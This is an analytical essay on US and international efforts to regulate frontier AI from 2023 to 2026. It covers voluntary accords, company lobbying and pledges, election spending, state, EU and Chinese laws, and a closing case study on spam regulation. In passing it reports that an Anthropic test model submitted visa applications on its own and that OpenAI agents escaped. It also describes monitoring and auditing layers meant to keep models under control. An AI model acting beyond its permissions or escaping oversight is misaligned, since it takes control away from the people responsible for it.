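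Three years later, Washington had chosen a voluntary accord. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that it lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. Without either, an embedded evaluator invited in by Fenwick would have nobody else to go to if its managers ignored her findings.

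Wheeler bases his alternative on the duty of care, the old common-law principle that anyone who provides a product or service must anticipate the harm it may do and try to reduce it. In *With AI, we need both competition and safety*, Wheeler and Levin (2024) propose a supervised process for developing standards, a market that rewards companies for exceeding them, and continuing oversight of compliance. Industry would have a large role. In the version that Brookings published, they want the government to act "less as a dictator of practices and more of an overseer", and cite the American Medical Association as an example of useful collaboration within a profession.

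Wheeler's supervised standards are close to Hassabis's FINRA-like body, provided that a government agency actually supervises that body. According to an article in Lawfare, such a body differs from ordinary self-regulation in having legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. The Frontier Model Forum, to which every major American lab except xAI belongs, has none of the three.

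The argument is weaker on where the overseers would come from. Another Brookings article calls for an expert federal agency, noting that railroads and atomic power both needed institutions with authority and expertise. But according to Tech Policy Press, most of the people who can evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them, and nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power is in private hands. The same article argues that a system that depends on which chief executive is in charge doesn't count as a safety regime, but that a federal review under heavy industry influence would be no better. A new agency would have to hire many of those experts, and pay them accordingly, before its standards meant much.

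### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, launched a public campaign against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees. They also accuse it of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation.

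*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CAIS gave three more specific grounds: Anthropic had pitched self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, had in February dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24.

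The signatories include the heads of several groups that want to pause AI and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build it as fast as possible. That breadth got the statement noticed, but it limits what a legislator can learn from it. Someone who defends open-source AI could sign a statement against "self-serving regulation" because they think Anthropic's rules would be too strict, while a campaigner for a pause could sign it because they think the rules would be too weak.

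The charge about self-improvement is the most serious, and Anthropic's statements about its research largely support it. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, one of the groups behind the Senate letter, asked in October why anyone should trust Anthropic after its draft bill leaked. Amodei responded by appealing to the "race to the top" (Newsroom America, *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative*, 2026).

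The "race to the top" theory predicts that rivals will copy Anthropic's good practices. Some large developers did, publishing safety frameworks after Anthropic published its own. But Anthropic said it dropped its pledge to pause because its rivals were not holding back, so by its own account the race to the top had failed on its most demanding commitment.

The word "quietly" is unfair, since Anthropic announced the change and its chief science officer discussed it with *TIME*. The statement also applies an absolute standard, so it can be true without Anthropic being worse than its competitors. In December 2025 Anthropic got the highest score in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which was a C+, and the institute judged that even the strongest performers lacked independent oversight. (The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, later signed the statement.)

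### What the companies told legislators

OpenAI's position on regulation has changed a great deal. In September 2022, the company sent European officials a paper arguing that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as "high-risk" under the AI Act, the category with the heaviest duties. *TIME* published the paper in June 2023, a month after Altman asked the Senate for licensing. The text that the European Parliament adopted that June did not put these systems in the high-risk category. Altman had also said in May that OpenAI would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the law, but he withdrew the threat within days.

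OpenAI had a respectable case for what it wanted, because the high-risk category was meant for particular uses, such as screening job applicants. Altman's own statements are harder to reconcile. In May 2025, when Senator Ted Cruz asked him what a heavy-handed, European-style prior approval process would do to America's position in AI, Altman said it would be "disastrous". Two years earlier he had asked a different Senate panel for a licensing agency, and by November 2026 he was again proposing something close to prior approval.

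California's SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and answer to the state's attorney general. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it in 2024. OpenAI said such rules should come from the federal government. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the bill.

In July 2024, Anthropic asked the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, to drop a proposed new agency and greatly narrow the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After he accepted many of its requests, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom in August that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it wasn't certain, and it did not formally endorse the bill. Critics say that Anthropic watered the bill down. Its defenders reply that it was trying to make the bill weak enough to pass. Newsom vetoed the bill in September, so nobody found out whether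 the concessions were worth making.

In 2026 Amodei asked for the government to have the power to stop a dangerous model before it hurts anyone, much like the power Anthropic had earlier wanted narrowed. His explanation is that the dangers are now clear enough to test for. That is plausible, given how much more AI models can do now than in 2024, but the company still fought to narrow such a power when a legislature was close to granting it.

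Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the milder successor, on September 8, 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it, according to *TechCrunch*, and trade groups to which Google belongs opposed it. In a letter to Newsom, OpenAI suggested that the state treat developers as compliant if they had made certain agreements with the federal government or the European Union. OpenAI and Meta welcomed the law after it was signed.

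Opposition to a bill this mild is more informative than support for it. Anthropic noted in its endorsement that the requirements would formalize what it and many other frontier developers already did, so it would have to change little under the bill. A company that lobbies against a requirement to publish its safety plan is unlikely to welcome an agency that can reject the plan. Anthropic has since told WIRED that transparency and self-reporting were no longer enough for the most powerful systems, and it is pushing states to pass tougher laws.

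### Money in the 2026 elections

Two rival networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, started in August 2025 with about $100 million promised. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reports that it had raised more than $125 million by February. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, lists another $25 million to the group from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The tracker also lists $65 million that Meta put into its own two committees, which had not yet spent anything.

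Public First, the other network, wants stronger safeguards. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action, and that Amodei personally gave $1 million to one of the network's super PACs.

Their biggest fight was over Bores, who ran in a Democratic congressional primary in New York in June. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

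Brockman's case is the clearest conflict between what a senior figure at a developer has asked for and what he has funded. He co-signed OpenAI's November memo calling for limits on superintelligence. Earlier that year, Leading the Future, a network he had helped fund, spent millions trying to keep the co-author of a binding state safety law out of Congress. The money was his own, not OpenAI's, and someone can consistently favor strict federal rules while opposing state ones, but Leading the Future was not campaigning for strict federal rules.

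By October 1, Greg Brockman had told staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). He may have changed his mind on his own or because of pressure from employees, which Lovely (2026) describes using internal messages in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*. Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

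Anthropic's spending fits its stated views better, but it may still have helped election campaigns indirectly. Sledge reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go toward elections. Yet Public First Action passed nearly $10 million in a single quarter to a super PAC that backed Bores. The nonprofit also received $30 million from donors it has not named, so it could have honored Anthropic's condition. But Anthropic's money could have paid for the nonprofit's other work and freed the rest for campaigning. Leading the Future has a disclosure problem too. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), it routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal rules.

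CNBC (2026) reported in July that both networks wanted to influence the federal bills then taking shape. Anthropic's donations are therefore good evidence that it wants a federal law with more safeguards than Leading the Future would accept, but they don't show that it would support the particular safeguards in the Senate letter.

### The pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training an AI system, and not to deploy it, if the company could not guarantee adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise on February 24, 2026, in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Futurism quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, telling *TIME* that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead". *TIME* reported that under the new policy Anthropic promises a delay only if its leaders think both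 that the company is leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

To illustrate Kaplan's reasoning, suppose Fenwick and two rivals are each a year away from a dangerous capability. If Fenwick alone stops for six months, one of the others still reaches it in a year. If all three stop, none reaches it for 18 months. Pausing alone would do some good, because one fewer company could have an accident, but Fenwick could lose its customers and its best researchers.

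Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, so it could have worked this out then. A pledge to stop matters mostly when stopping is expensive, and the company withdrew its pledge as that point approached. The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes the wider danger that looser commitments speed up development, which gives every company a reason to loosen its commitments further.

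Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September, saying the two companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks Anthropic's policy was flawed from the start because it concentrated on future catastrophes and neglected the harm chatbots already cause, for example through ordinary errors.

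The voluntary steps described earlier weigh against this objection, though Anthropic's delay in training its next models is awkward for both sides of the argument. Anthropic held back in November without a binding promise to do so, which suggests that its concern is real. The delay also showed that one company can slow down alone, at least for six weeks.

If no company can safely slow down alone for long, the obvious remedy is a law that slows all of them. Kaplan's argument is therefore a good reason to abandon a unilateral pledge, but not to weaken a bill. A company that relies on this argument should lobby for binding rules harder than anyone else, so its lobbying is a better test of its sincerity than its pledges.

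### How to tell whether a company means it

Congress could pass a good law without trusting the developers who asked for it. Their sincerity still matters, because they have the money and expertise to help or obstruct a bill, and because the United States relies on their voluntary commitments until one passes.

The most convincing evidence that a company's support is reliable would be public backing for a specific bill that would let the government stop the company's own next model, given before the bill passes. A company gives up nothing by praising regulation in general or by welcoming a law after the governor has signed it. It should also keep supporting the bill when legislators add something it dislikes, such as a longer waiting period.

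Companies could publish what their lobbyists ask for. The public learned what was in Anthropic's draft bill only because someone gave it to Politico, and learned about OpenAI's European paper only because *TIME* obtained it. If a developer posted every draft and proposed amendment on its website, outsiders could easily compare them with its chief executive's essays. This would be cheap, and competitors could gain little from it.

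A company's political spending should support the regulation that the essays call for. A company can't dictate how its president spends his own money, but it can disclose its own donations, leave trade groups that fight the rules it says it wants, and publicly disagree with a super PAC that its executives fund.

Developers could also replace unilateral pledges with conditional ones. Anthropic could, for example, promise to stop training for 60 days if OpenAI and Google DeepMind do the same, with embedded evaluators checking all three. The companies would need legal advice about antitrust, or the government support that Amodei has asked for. If the others refused, Anthropic would lose nothing, and their refusal would be public.

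## Whether rules for frontier AI are easy to agree

In July 2023, two months before Suleyman told Heaven that AI could be regulated, seven American companies promised the White House that independent experts would help test their models. Fortune (2023) noted that the promises did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Officials wrote in the Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* that they would also pursue bipartisan legislation. In September 2026, six companies promised at the White House to let outsiders audit their models. Four of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had also made the 2023 promises, and Congress had still not passed the legislation.

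Agreeing on rules proved harder at the US federal level than Suleyman predicted, but three American states, the European Union and China all adopted binding rules for AI developers in those three years.

| Date | Agreement or decision | Does it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies make safety promises at the White House | No |
| August 2023 | China's rules for generative AI services take effect | Yes |
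| October 2023 | President Biden orders developers to share safety test results | Yes, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU sign the Bletchley Declaration | No |
| May 2024 | 16 companies make safety commitments at the Seoul summit | No |
| August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force | Yes, in stages |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | No |
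| February 2025 | The US and UK decline to sign the Paris summit's statement | No |
| July 2025 | The US Senate rejects a ten-year ban on state AI laws | No |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | Yes |
| December 2025 | New York enacts the RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 |
| February 2026 | More than 80 countries endorse the New Delhi summit's declaration | No |
| June 2026 | Trump orders a voluntary review of new models | No |
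| 2026 | Illinois passes SB 315 | Yes |
| September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House accord | No |
| September and November 2026 | Trump and Xi discuss AI | No |
| December 2026 | Developers sign the Dumfries House Principles | Unclear |

### The White House accord

Companies can agree quickly. Amodei published the first of his autumn essays on September 12, 2026, and 17 days later Trump and six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft, where Suleyman runs AI, did not sign.

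*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and make sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team should check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls, and a committee of independent directors should make sure the company fixes any problems.

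Amodei's essay also called for limits on the rate of AI progress, but none of the four layers includes them. The accord also has no penalties. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls it a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes. Two weeks before the signing, Trump had dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). He now told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi's *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026).

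Trump's opposition is the main reason the accord is voluntary, but a president also has limited power to impose duties on private companies without Congress. Biden's order on test results relied on a 1950 defense production law and lasted only until the next president took office.

The government has since put some pressure on the companies. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, a new federal task force told developers to report any rogue behavior and fix it immediately. The task force's leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The charter it adopted on October 15 gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the task force discussed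 no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

In December, nine weeks after the signing, the companies accepted deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, each company should form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. No deadline applies to the audit itself, so Fenwick, the imaginary developer from earlier, could give its auditor no work until summer and still meet the deadline for hiring one.

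LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls these deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the accord in many ways a positive step but notes that questions remain. The accord is more specific than the promises of 2023. Outsiders will be able to check in January whether each company has an auditor, which they could not have done with the earlier version.

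Developers including Microsoft signed the Dumfries House Principles in December after two months of negotiation. King Charles had invited the participants to a meeting in Scotland. LaCasse reports that the ten principles include building models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keeping humans in control. Few developers would object to either of these, which probably explains why they agreed so quickly.

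### States, Europe and China

California needed two attempts to pass a frontier AI law. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the legislature passed a narrowed version that August. Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting.

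Newsom turned to a group of experts, who wrote *The California Report*. In July 2025, Wiener amended another bill to include transparency rules along the lines they suggested. Newsom signed it as SB 53 on September 29, exactly a year after the veto. This was very fast for a law on a new technology. The White House accord followed on the same date in 2026.

But the law was also much weaker than the bill Newsom had vetoed. SB 53 does not require annual outside audits or forbid a developer to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have. It also limits fines to $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, a developer could have been fined up to 10 percent of what it had spent on computing to train the model for a first violation that caused harm, or $14 million for a $140 million training run.

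New York dropped a similar ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. The ban was in the RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, three months after Alex Bores and a colleague introduced it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after legislators had agreed to replace much of the text with wording close to California's. The changes also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. New York kept one stricter rule, which gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of California's usual 15 days. Illinois passed its own transparency law, SB 315, in 2026.

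The European Union adopted a power to take a model off the market, but reaching agreement was slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, with no rules for general-purpose models. By November 2023, negotiators wanted to add some, but France, Germany and Italy objected and suggested codes of conduct instead, partly to protect their own AI companies.

The compromise created two sets of duties. Developers of general-purpose models generally have to document them, summarize their training data and follow copyright law. Only developers of the most powerful models, which the law presumes to be those above its compute threshold, must also test for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The law took effect in August 2024 and these duties began to apply a year later. The Commission's power to enforce them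 began in August 2026, more than five years after the first proposal.

The EU has delayed other parts of the law, so companies that lose the argument over a law can still gain time before it applies. The rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. The EU postponed them to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

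China was the fastest. Its internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and brought a final version into force that August. A service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the regulator. Officials dropped a demand that developers guarantee the accuracy of their training data, and they exempted systems not offered to the public. The rules are mainly about political control of what chatbots tell people, so democracies wouldn't want to copy them. Still, China's speed suggests that agreement depends more on how many people can block a rule than on how hard the rule is to write.

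### Congress and the fight over state laws

Many people in Washington can block a rule, and even the voluntary review that Trump ordered in June 2026 was delayed and shortened before he signed it. PPC Land reports that Politico published a draft on May 22 that gave the government 90 days to examine a model before its release. Trump had planned to sign it in late May but held off after industry figures, including David Sacks, objected. According to *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, senior aides persuaded him that the administration could not put off a framework indefinitely. He signed it on June 2, with the review cut to 30 days and few other changes of substance. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

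On the day of the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed compulsory rules. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes his bill, which would create an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. Developers would have to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

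Warner asked for unanimous consent, which any one senator can refuse, and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. The bill didn't have a number yet, so its failure is only weak evidence of how an ordinary vote would go. Cruz's reasons are more informative, because he also said he was working on a catastrophic-risk bill with a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar, and the Republican majority leader, John Thune. He shares the concern about safety but could not accept Warner's approach.

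He said the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he wanted a role for "independent judges". Anthropic's October draft left the decision to a court, but Amodei's November essay gave it to an agency. An agency can employ people who understand the tests and can act within days, but a president can pressure it more easily than a judge. Such pressure is plausible, because earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on military uses of its models. A senator of either party might reasonably want strict testing and still hesitate to let the other party's president decide which company fails the tests.

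Cruz also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. Congress has been stuck since 2025 on whether federal law should override state laws, which is called pre-emption. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters of pre-emption tried again that autumn with the annual defense bill, but failed. In December, Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so SB 53 took effect in January as planned.

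Neither supporters nor opponents of AI regulation badly need a bargain in which opponents of state laws get a single national rulebook in return for accepting strict federal standards. Californians already have SB 53, and would be worse off if Congress replaced it with something weaker. Opponents of regulation would rather have no federal standards, and can keep fighting the state laws one at a time. The large developers, who have to follow every state's rules, may want a deal more than either side. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported that OpenAI was the most supportive of bipartisan talks in Cruz's committee.

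The division only partly follows party lines. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wants mandatory testing before release and plans a bill on developers' liability, according to Roll Call. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have their own bill and pressed congressional leaders for a vote on it in September. So at least three groups of senators were working on AI safety at once. Warner said he had not talked to any member who thought Congress should do nothing. But each senator can support action and still oppose the bill that is on the floor.

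LaCasse describes the next Congress, which meets in January 2027 after the November 3 midterm elections, as led by Democrats. They will choose which bills come up for a vote, and most of them are unlikely to accept pre-emption without strong federal standards. Unpassed bills expire with the old Congress, so Warner and the others will have to reintroduce theirs. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, has already sent legislators a seven-point plan that includes a standalone AI regulator.

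But Trump will still be president, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. Most Senate bills also need 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. A federal AI law in 2027 would therefore need support from a good number of Republicans, and probably Trump's signature. He has already signed the June order and then the accord, which seemed unlikely when he revoked Biden's order. But he may not sign a law that lets officials stop a model, since he has told reporters that the companies understand they have to police themselves.

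### Summits and talks with China

Governments have found it easy to agree at summits when the agreements require little of them. Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, five months after announcing it. The United States, China, the EU and 26 other countries signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, but the declaration imposed no duties. At the Seoul summit the following May, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks and to say what level of risk would be intolerable.

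Later hosts moved the focus away from safety. France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit, and about 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. A year later India held the AI Impact Summit, where the danger that had prompted the first meeting, at Bletchley, was a minor theme. More than 80 countries, including the United States, endorsed the summit's declaration, which was again voluntary. That was roughly three times the number that had signed at Bletchley.

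The one binding treaty on AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024 after about two years of negotiation, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed it. To get agreement, the negotiators exempted national security and let each country choose how to apply the treaty to private companies. It binds only the countries that ratify it, and it deals more with human rights and democracy than with dangerous models.

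The United States and China have made less progress, although an agreement between them would matter most. Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva the following May but announced no joint result. In November 2024, the two leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment took a year and is not legally binding, but both governments published it, so each can cite the other's account.

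The agreements of 2026 are vaguer. After Trump and Xi met in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump spoke afterwards of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that, according to the Chinese account, the two countries would keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, claiming the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

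An unwritten promise is better than none because officials can build on it, but the two governments may understand it differently. If an officer approves 80 targets an hour from a computer-generated list, one government could call that human control while the other calls it a rubber stamp. The term "super intelligence" is also ambiguous. Trump's accord uses it to refer broadly to AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, while OpenAI's November memo uses it for something that could outgrow human understanding. An agreement to limit it could therefore apply to a chatbot or to something that does not exist yet.

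Amodei has ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He thinks the most feasible is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A shared duty to test models before release would be harder, and a limit on the speed of AI self-improvement harder still. He argues that each country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compares such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. The comparison suggests that distrust need not prevent an agreement, since the United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other at least as much as the United States and China do. But the Cold War rivals could check compliance by counting missile silos from satellites. Neither the September dialogue nor the November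 talks produced even the ban on dangerous uses that Amodei considers most feasible.

Rivalry with China also makes agreement at home harder. Cruz framed AI as an economic and ideological race when he blocked Warner's bill. The usual argument is that American rules would slow American companies while Chinese ones carried on. Chinese developers have had to follow binding rules since 2023, which weakens the argument. But those rules don't limit how capable a model may become, so the argument still mostly holds against pacing. It is weak against incident reporting or a 45-day test, which would reduce a developer's lead very little.

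### Public opinion and the speed of past laws

The best evidence that rules should be easy to agree on is that most Americans want them. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55 percent thought slowing AI development would be good, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80 percent, including large majorities of both parties, said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development.

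Polls like these show that a politician could vote for AI rules without much fear of the voters, but not that voters would punish one who didn't. For years, more than 80 percent of Americans have told pollsters that they want background checks on all gun sales, but Congress has not required them. A small group that cares intensely, and donates accordingly, can outlast a large majority that cares moderately. The Straits Times also reports that AI executives and investors made some of the biggest personal donations to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political committee, in 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million. Poll questions about slowing AI also leave out the details on which senators disagree, such as whether a board or a judge should make the final decision.

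The state laws are better evidence, because California and New York each went from a bill to a signed law within a year, while the industry was divided and a great deal of money was at stake. Suleyman's optimism looks reasonable for rules like these, but he was talking about limits that AI systems must not cross and licenses for self-improvement, and no American legislature has enacted either. When a bill limited what developers could release, the governor vetoed the bill or had the limit removed.

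Congress can also move quickly in an emergency. ABC News points to the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, when presidents worked with a Congress that the other party wholly or partly controlled. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Warner said. The laws passed in those crises mostly spent money, which is easier than restricting an industry. The accounting law of 2002 is a closer comparison. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, but reform bills were still stalled in Congress the following June, when WorldCom admitted to a much larger fraud. The Senate passed its bill 97 to 0 three weeks later, and the president signed the final law before the end of July.

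AI's first big scandal has had a similar effect to Enron's. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped. By early December several bills were in circulation but, as VandeHei and Allen put it, there were "no new laws, no real enforcement". A second, worse incident could well get one of those bills through Congress within weeks. Supporters of regulation can improve that law by settling now who may block a model and what happens to state laws, because there will be no time to do so after the incident.

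## Whether regulation reduced spam, intimate-image abuse, terrorist material and illegal sales online

In 2023, Suleyman told Heaven that existing frameworks would work for AI and gave four examples of success from the internet, which Battelle quotes. "We've done a pretty good job with spam," he said. He said revenge porn had been "in a bad place three to five years ago" but had improved. He also thought it was pretty difficult to find terrorist material or buy weapons and drugs online.

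An example supports his argument only if the problem is under control and regulation is a large part of the reason. If companies solved a problem for commercial reasons, their success is weak evidence about what governments can do.

### Why a count of removals can mislead

Platforms and regulators usually report how much bad material they have removed. Suppose an imaginary video site removes 4,000 terrorist videos in one year and 8,000 in the next. Here are two ways that could happen:

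| | Videos uploaded | Share the site finds | Videos removed | Videos left online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10,000 | 40% | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Second year, if detection improves | 10,000 | 80% | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Second year, if uploads double | 20,000 | 40% | 8,000 | 12,000 |

The site would publish the same figure, 8,000, in both cases, but would leave six times as many videos online in one as in the other.

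Similarly, Facebook removed 1.9 million pieces of terrorist content in the first quarter of 2018, 9.4 million in the second and 3 million in the third. Removals rose in the second quarter because Facebook had started searching for old posts it had missed, not because terrorists were posting five times as much.

How quickly a site removes content also matters. If most viewers see a video on its first day, deleting it a week later raises the site's removal count but prevents very few views. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) found that takedowns of illegal content failed in this way.

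A better measure is what companies call prevalence, the share of bad content in a random sample of what people see. Facebook estimated that hate speech made up 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views in late 2020 and about 2 in early 2022. But the company decides what counts as hate speech, and it narrowed its definition in January 2025. Researchers can avoid that problem by surveying victims or trying to buy illegal goods, but they do so less often.

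### Spam

The main American law on spam is the CAN-SPAM Act, which took effect on January 1, 2004. It allows unsolicited email, but senders must tell the truth about who they are and what the message is about, give a postal address, and let people opt out of more messages. The act also overrode stricter state laws, including one in California that would have required senders to get permission first.

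In *CAN SPAM Act*, the criminologist Kigerl (2009) tested the law on 2.07 million spam emails from 1998 to 2008, collected from bait addresses that exist only to attract spam. He found no change in the monthly amount of spam when the law took effect, or in the amount that seemed to come from the United States. The law had no effect on compliance with two of the three requirements he tested, and compliance with the third fell. An earlier, much smaller study he cites found that 14.3 percent of spam complied with the law six months after it took effect, and only 5.7 percent two years after.

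The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, judged it more favorably. In 2005 it told Congress that consumers were getting less spam than in 2003, and it credited both better technology and law enforcement. By then it had brought 21 cases under the act. But it also thought that the act mostly codified what honest marketers already did, and that technology might be the most useful tool against "outlaw" spammers, who hid their identities and ignored the rules.

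The FTC had good evidence about spam filters because it had run a controlled test. Staff created 50 email addresses at a provider with no spam filter and 50 at each of two providers with filters, then posted the addresses around the internet. *FTC Touts Anti-Spam Technologies* (Carlson, 2005) reports that after five weeks the unfiltered addresses had received 8,885 spam emails, while the two filtered groups had received 1,208 and 422. If spammers sent similar amounts to all three groups, the filters stopped about 86 and 95 percent of the spam.

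Filters may at first have increased the amount of spam sent. If a filter stops 95 percent of messages, a spammer has to send 20 times as many to reach the same number of inboxes, and sending them costs very little. Kigerl's 2009 paper cites estimates that spam was 45 percent of email in 2003 and 97 percent in 2009. The problem would have seemed to be getting much worse from traffic alone, even though many people's inboxes were getting cleaner.

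Spam's share of email then fell as well. Kaspersky, a security company, put it at 82.2 percent in 2010 and 72.1 percent in 2012. Bisson (2018) reports a Kaspersky figure of about 56 percent for 2017, and Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025* gives 44.99 percent. The share is therefore back to roughly where it was when Congress passed the law, although the early estimates came from other sources and may not be comparable.

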